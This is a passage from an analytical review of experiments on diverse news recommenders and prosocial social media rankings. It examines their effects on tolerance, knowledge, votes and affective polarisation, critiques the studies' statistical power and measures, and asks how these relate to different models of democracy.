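The most encouraging result comes from *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2022), a Swiss experiment that gave 265 people a news app for five weeks. The app collected articles from six German-language outlets across the political spectrum and hid which outlet each came from. The control group got the newest articles first. A "narrow" group got articles that matched each reader's politics, and a "diverse" group got articles from the whole political range, with slightly more from the centre.

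The software labelled articles by their readers' politics, not by their text. Each participant had answered more than 20 political questions, and an article's label was the average position of the people who had read it for more than ten seconds, with extra weight for those who liked it. A right-wing column read mostly by left-wing people could therefore be labelled left-wing. Heitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but when they checked 100 articles by hand, most fitted their labels.

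After five weeks, participants rated the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views." The average answer was 4.03, with a standard deviation of 0.72. The regression puts the diverse group 1.44 points above the control group, a remarkably large difference. But this figure applies only to the most conservative readers, because the regression lets the effect vary with political position, from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal):

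Effect on tolerance = 1.44 − 2.57 × political position

The estimated effect of diverse recommendations on tolerance is 1.44 for a reader at 0 on the political scale, 0.16 for one at 0.5 and −1.12 for one at 1, the most liberal end. Heitz and colleagues write that tolerance increased less among liberals, but their figures imply that the most liberal readers in the diverse group were less tolerant than similar readers in the control group. A straight line can exaggerate effects at the ends of a scale, so this negative effect may not be real. Still, the 1.44 applies only to readers at 0, so it doesn't show that diverse recommendations raised tolerance on average.

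The final analysis included only 28 people from the diverse group, 35 from the narrow group and 88 from the control group. With so few people, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect. Heitz and colleagues also excluded almost everyone who used the app for less than three hours. If the diverse list drove away some less tolerant people, those who stayed would seem more tolerant even if nobody had changed. Nobody measured tolerance at the start, so the groups may already have differed then.

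The difference in what people read was small too. On political scales from −1 to 1, the average distance between readers and the articles they read was 0.43 in the diverse group and 0.35 in the control group. Participants in all three groups rated the news as equally varied. Such a small difference is unlikely to have greatly changed how conservatives felt about opposing views.

A larger experiment in the Netherlands found much less. In *It ain't easy*, Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) showed each of 715 people one of six news selections, which combined low or high levels of activating language with low, medium or high levels of minority voices. The articles were about a proposed transgender law, according to Snurb's (2024) notes on a conference talk by Mattis, *Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification*. Participants explored the articles in an experimental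 news app and then voted on the law.

Mattis and colleagues measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of the outgroup and political participation. *It ain't easy* reports that the selections had at best very small effects on any of these once the analysis accounted for people's backgrounds and attitudes. Extreme selections may have made people less satisfied with the news they got.

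With about 240 people at each level of minority voices, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, so it is decent evidence against a large immediate effect but could have missed a small one. Snurb also records the suggestion that positive and negative effects cancelled out. For example, an angry column by a transgender woman might win over one reader and irritate another, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers can test this by deciding in advance which groups they expect to react differently.

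The two experiments don't contradict each other, since one varied political position for five weeks and the other varied voices and tone in a single session. But the Dutch result deserves more weight, because its sample was nearly five times as large and the researchers registered their plans beforehand.

### Participation, knowledge and votes

Heitz and colleagues modelled their diverse list on Helberger's participatory recommender, so participation was a more natural test of it than tolerance. They found no difference in how often people said they voted, signed petitions or discussed politics. They also found no difference in "political knowledgeability", but this measure combined people's own ratings of their knowledge, interest and political influence rather than testing what they knew. Five weeks may be too short for people to change how they take part in politics, especially if there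 is nothing to vote on.

Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News* describes a plan to give people in the German state of Lower Saxony a news app for the four weeks before its October 2022 election. One version would show parties in proportion to their support in the polls, another would show them equally often, and a third would show the three biggest parties disproportionately often. The group using the third version would be 1.4 times as large as each of the others, so that the study as a whole wouldn't favour any party.

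*When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023) compares 65 people who got the news as published with 78 whose app gave priority to small parties. The second group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and other small parties. The groups also differed in what they knew about the Liberals and the far right, but not in which parties they preferred. *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the same experiment, also links exposure to small parties with more knowledge of their candidates.

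The groups did differ in how many people voted for the Social Democrats. Lischka and colleagues conclude that the app wasn't responsible, because people's party preferences before and after the experiment could explain the votes in a regression. However, the regression also controlled for what people had read and learned during the experiment, which could have hidden an effect if the app changed votes by changing what people knew. The sample is also far too small to settle whether the app changed votes. A newspaper would worry about a shift of two percentage points, but with groups of 65 and 78 people, the experiment could easily have detected only a shift of more than 20 points in a large party's vote.

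*Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* also reports that intensive reading about a party can change the direction of people's attitudes towards its issues. But people chose how much to read, so growing interest in the party may have caused both the reading and the change in attitude.

The gain in knowledge seems more plausible, since people can hardly learn about a candidate they never come across. *Nudges for news recommenders* found a similar effect in a seven-day experiment with a British news app. When the app placed environmental stories prominently and highlighted them, people chose them more often, spent longer on them and remembered more. Simplifying the text had no significant effect. Mattis's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Nudging News Engagement*, describes such effects as relatively small, with people being, for example, 1.5 times as likely to click on a promoted article.

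Remembering a story is a more modest goal than becoming politically active, but it may be enough for a liberal newspaper, which only has to make people aware of a problem, as a burglar alarm does. Even this effect is politically sensitive before an election, because a newspaper that gives all parties equal space may make the small ones better known. Supporters of the deliberative model would welcome this, but a large party could reasonably complain that the newspaper was helping its rivals.

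### Balanced news and polarisation

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, ran nearly identical experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. They collected thousands of articles about migration from mainstream, left-wing and right-wing outlets and removed the outlets' names. In a preliminary survey, people who were left-wing, centrist, right-wing or uninterested in politics each rated a few articles. Two recommenders then learned what each group liked.

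In the main experiments, participants chose one of six articles to read, then got six new suggestions, and repeated this several times in one session. A one-sided recommender suggested articles that people with similar politics had liked. A balanced recommender took half its suggestions from those articles and half from articles that people with different politics had liked. A control group got random articles.

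The one-sided recommender increased ideological polarisation on migration among political moderates, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in both countries. It had no significant effect on affective polarisation. The balanced recommender didn't change ideological polarisation, but in Germany it did change affective polarisation, by an amount that depended on how extreme people's politics were. The regression gives these differences from the control group, in degrees on the thermometer, for people from the political centre (1) to the far left or right (6):

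| Political extremity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −5.5 | −3.9 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| United States | −2.8 | −1.5 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +3.9 |

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that balanced news made moderate Germans less hostile to other parties and politically extreme Germans more hostile. The finding for moderates is fairly secure. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the effect on centrists between −9 and −2 degrees. The finding for politically extreme Germans is weak, because the same calculation gives a range from about −4 to +8 degrees for the most extreme participants. The evidence shows that the benefit shrank as people's views became more extreme, but it does not establish that balanced news increased hostility in the most extreme group.

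None of the American effects on affective polarisation was significant. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that hostility between Democrats and Republicans may already be too hardened for one session to change. The effect may also be the same in both countries. For an American of average extremity, the estimate is close to 0, give or take about 5 degrees, and the average German effect of −3.2 is well within that range.

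The "balanced" recommender also had a surprising effect on what people read. On a scale from 0 to 5, this was the average number of articles people read that their own political group had liked:

| Participants | One-sided | Balanced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing Germans | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Right-wing Germans | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Left-wing Americans | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Right-wing Americans | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

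Centrists and people uninterested in politics behaved like the left-wing participants. They received a mix of suggestions and mostly picked the ones that suited them, so the random group read the least congenial news. The fall in hostility among moderate Germans is therefore hard to attribute to more contact with opposing views, since the balanced group apparently had less such contact than the control group.

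Article quality is a possible explanation, because every article in the balanced selection had pleased somebody in the preliminary survey, while the random selection also included articles that nobody had liked. Researchers could test this by adding a group that gets articles chosen at random from the well-liked ones.

### How social media feeds differ

Much of the research on polarisation concerns social media, and a method that improves a social media feed may have little to correct on a news site. A newspaper's recommender chooses among articles the newspaper has commissioned, edited and checked. A feed on Facebook or X contains posts by anyone, many of them insulting or false, and mixes politics with jokes and holiday photos. Users also shape their feeds by following accounts, and politicians and activists adapt their posts to rank higher.

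Researchers can change a platform's ranking without its permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepts posts and reorders them before they appear on screen. This works on computers but not in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X with 1,256 Americans in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

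The experiment lasted ten days, and the ranking changed after the third day. In one part, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the users' own politics. Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice these estimates.

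Fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, posts written or posts shared. About three quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Demotion and promotion had effects of similar size, although demotion cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and promotion raised it by only 23%. This suggests that adding a hostile post did several times as much harm as removing one did good, perhaps because the added posts came from the user's own side, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

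### Bridging and other prosocial rankings

Some researchers want to promote posts that bring people together as well as demote hostile ones. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to groups who normally disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans like one post, while 50% of each party like another. A platform that ranks posts by the average of the two parties' approval rates would place the first post higher, 55% to 50%. Bridging-based ranking could instead use the lower of the two rates, which would place the second post higher, 50% to 20%.

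Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested two kinds of bridging and several other ideas, three of which they had chosen through a competition. Their sample was 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension either left the feeds alone or changed them in one of five ways:

| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
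|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts up for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved posts down for insults, moral outrage and similar features | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals sounded conservative or the reverse | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
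| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

"Bridging" means different things in this table. Diverse Approval promotes posts that both parties approve of, while Uprank Bridging promotes posts written in a certain style. A compassionate post about abortion may please only one party, so it could fall under Diverse Approval and rise under Uprank Bridging. Platforms that want to bridge divides therefore have to decide what bridging means, as newspapers have to do with diversity.

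Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades. The difference is still tiny, because if one picked a random person from each group, the one with the changed feed would be less polarised about 50.8% of the time.

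The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, including the polarisation index. Ten independent tests at the usual threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, so a barely significant result needs some support. The polarisation result has that support because the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction and the effect resembles the one Piccardi and colleagues found. General trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100.

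Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, even for people who got extra news. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts they didn't follow. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the effect on business would depend on the platform.

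### Political effects without polarisation

Some experiments compare a platform's own algorithm with a feed that shows the newest posts first. Researchers working with Meta tested such a feed on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and found no effect on polarisation. Ludwig and colleagues point out that this feed was more varied but contained more hate speech and untrustworthy news, which may have offset any benefit.

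Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give another reason for caution about such null results. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Affective polarisation didn't change significantly in either direction. But people who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, their opinion of Ukraine's president became less favourable.

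People who switched the algorithm off didn't move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they switch it off. Researchers who had only tested switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political effect.

If a recommender moved all its readers in the same political direction, the gap between them might stay the same, and a test of polarisation would not detect the change. A newsroom that tests a new ranking should therefore also ask readers for their opinions on current issues, particularly if the ranking is supposed to be neutral.

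### Why the results differ

The experiments that used a thermometer can be compared, at least roughly:

| Intervention | Exposure | Improvement (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier attempts to reduce polarisation | Mostly one session | 5.4 |
| Balanced recommender, Germany | One session | 3.2 |
| Balanced recommender, United States | One session | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | Seven days | 2.1 |
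| Five prosocial rankings | Up to six months | 1.5 |

The first figure comes from a meta-analysis that Stray and colleagues cite. The figure for X covers only warmth towards the other party, while those for the recommenders and prosocial rankings describe the gap between parties.

This table does not show that effects shrink with time, because the interventions also differed. People in a one-session experiment give the material their attention and answer questions immediately afterwards, whereas in a field experiment the changed posts compete with everything else people see, including unchanged feeds on their phones. The smaller numbers are probably a better guide to what a publisher could achieve in a few months. Ludwig and colleagues expect daily use over years to have stronger effects than one session, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

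The comparison group matters at least as much as the duration. Heitz and colleagues compared their diverse list with the newest articles from six outlets, which were already varied. The prosocial rankings replaced feeds that platforms had designed to hold people's attention. A newspaper whose ordinary front page includes several viewpoints has less room for improvement than a one-sided newspaper or X.

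For the same reason, the success of Add News doesn't show that a newspaper should change its ranking. Add News inserted professional journalism between social media posts, and a newspaper's readers already get professional journalism. The result better supports giving news more prominence on platforms.

The type of change may matter too. Simply showing people more from the other side has produced contradictory results. In one field experiment, Americans who subscribed to opposing news outlets on Facebook became slightly less polarised, but in another, by the sociologist Chris Bail and colleagues, exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The results could differ because of what people saw, since opposing views can range from reasoned articles to insults.

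Demoting hostile posts avoids this problem, and it worked on X. In the prosocial test, promoting constructive posts reduced polarisation significantly only when the ranking also demoted toxic ones. But the difference between the rankings with and without demotion wasn't itself significant, so we can't yet conclude that demotion is essential. Most news sites would have little comparable content to demote, except perhaps in the comments.

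Effects this small are also very hard for a newsroom to detect. It would need about 21,500 answers per group to have a good chance of finding a difference of 0.027 standard deviations by comparing scores at the end of an experiment. Measuring the same people before and after reduces the number needed, but few publishers could collect even a fraction of those answers. They would do better to measure something that recommendations affect more directly, such as whether readers of stories about a disputed law can state the main argument against their own view.

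### Fair tests for different democratic models

Tolerance is a suitable test for a deliberative recommender, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe as confronting people with viewpoints they hadn't considered. But the statement Heitz and colleagues used is a weak version of that test, because someone can feel able to relate to other opinions without knowing any of the reasons for them. In a stricter test, readers would explain an opposing view, and supporters of that view would judge whether the explanation was fair.

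A participatory recommender that succeeds in raising participation could also increase ideological polarisation. If it persuaded more people to speak at public hearings, it might strengthen their opinions, because people who campaign for a cause tend to become committed to it. The feeling thermometer is also a questionable measure for this kind of recommender. In the prosocial test, the gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, and someone who wants citizens to join parties and work for them might regard that as a loss.

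Supporters of the liberal model could object that a hidden attempt to make people more tolerant is manipulation, even if it works. They would ask instead whether readers knew enough to vote and could control what they saw. The shift in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found would worry them more than a failure to reduce polarisation.

The conflict is sharpest for the critical model, in which readers should hear angry people whom others ignore. In the earlier example of the farm-emissions law, if a newspaper recommended the column by tenants who live beside a pig farm, readers who had never thought about the tenants might start to resent landowners and the party that defends them. A thermometer would record this as harm, although the recommendation was meant to make readers see an injustice.

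Bridging can work against this aim. If most supporters of both main parties dislike a migrant worker's complaint, a ranking based on approval from both sides will put it near the bottom. A ranking that demotes moral outrage will do the same if the complaint is angry enough. Young's objection to making calm reason the standard for public debate applies here too, because such a ranking favours people who can describe their problems calmly.

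In *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, Sax takes an agonistic view and wants conflict to be productive. Stray and colleagues also cite agonistic theory to defend their position, since they want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. The two positions are compatible if lower affective polarisation means that people treat opponents as adversaries instead of enemies.

The thermometer doesn't quite measure whether people see the other party as an adversary or an enemy. Someone who rates a party at 10 degrees may still accept its right to govern if it wins, while someone who rates it at 40 may want to ban it. Support for partisan violence is a closer measure of this distinction, and the prosocial rankings didn't significantly change that support. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge research that finds little connection between disliking the other party and supporting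 undemocratic behaviour.

Mattis and colleagues measured, among other things, support for a law that affects a minority and tolerance of people outside one's own group. Such measures suit a critical recommender better than a feeling thermometer does, but they describe only the readers and don't measure whether marginalised people feel they were heard fairly.

Whichever test a newsroom chooses, it should also decide beforehand which side effects it won't accept. A campaigning newspaper might accept that its readers become angrier about the treatment of farm workers, but drop the new ranking if more of them support violence against farmers.
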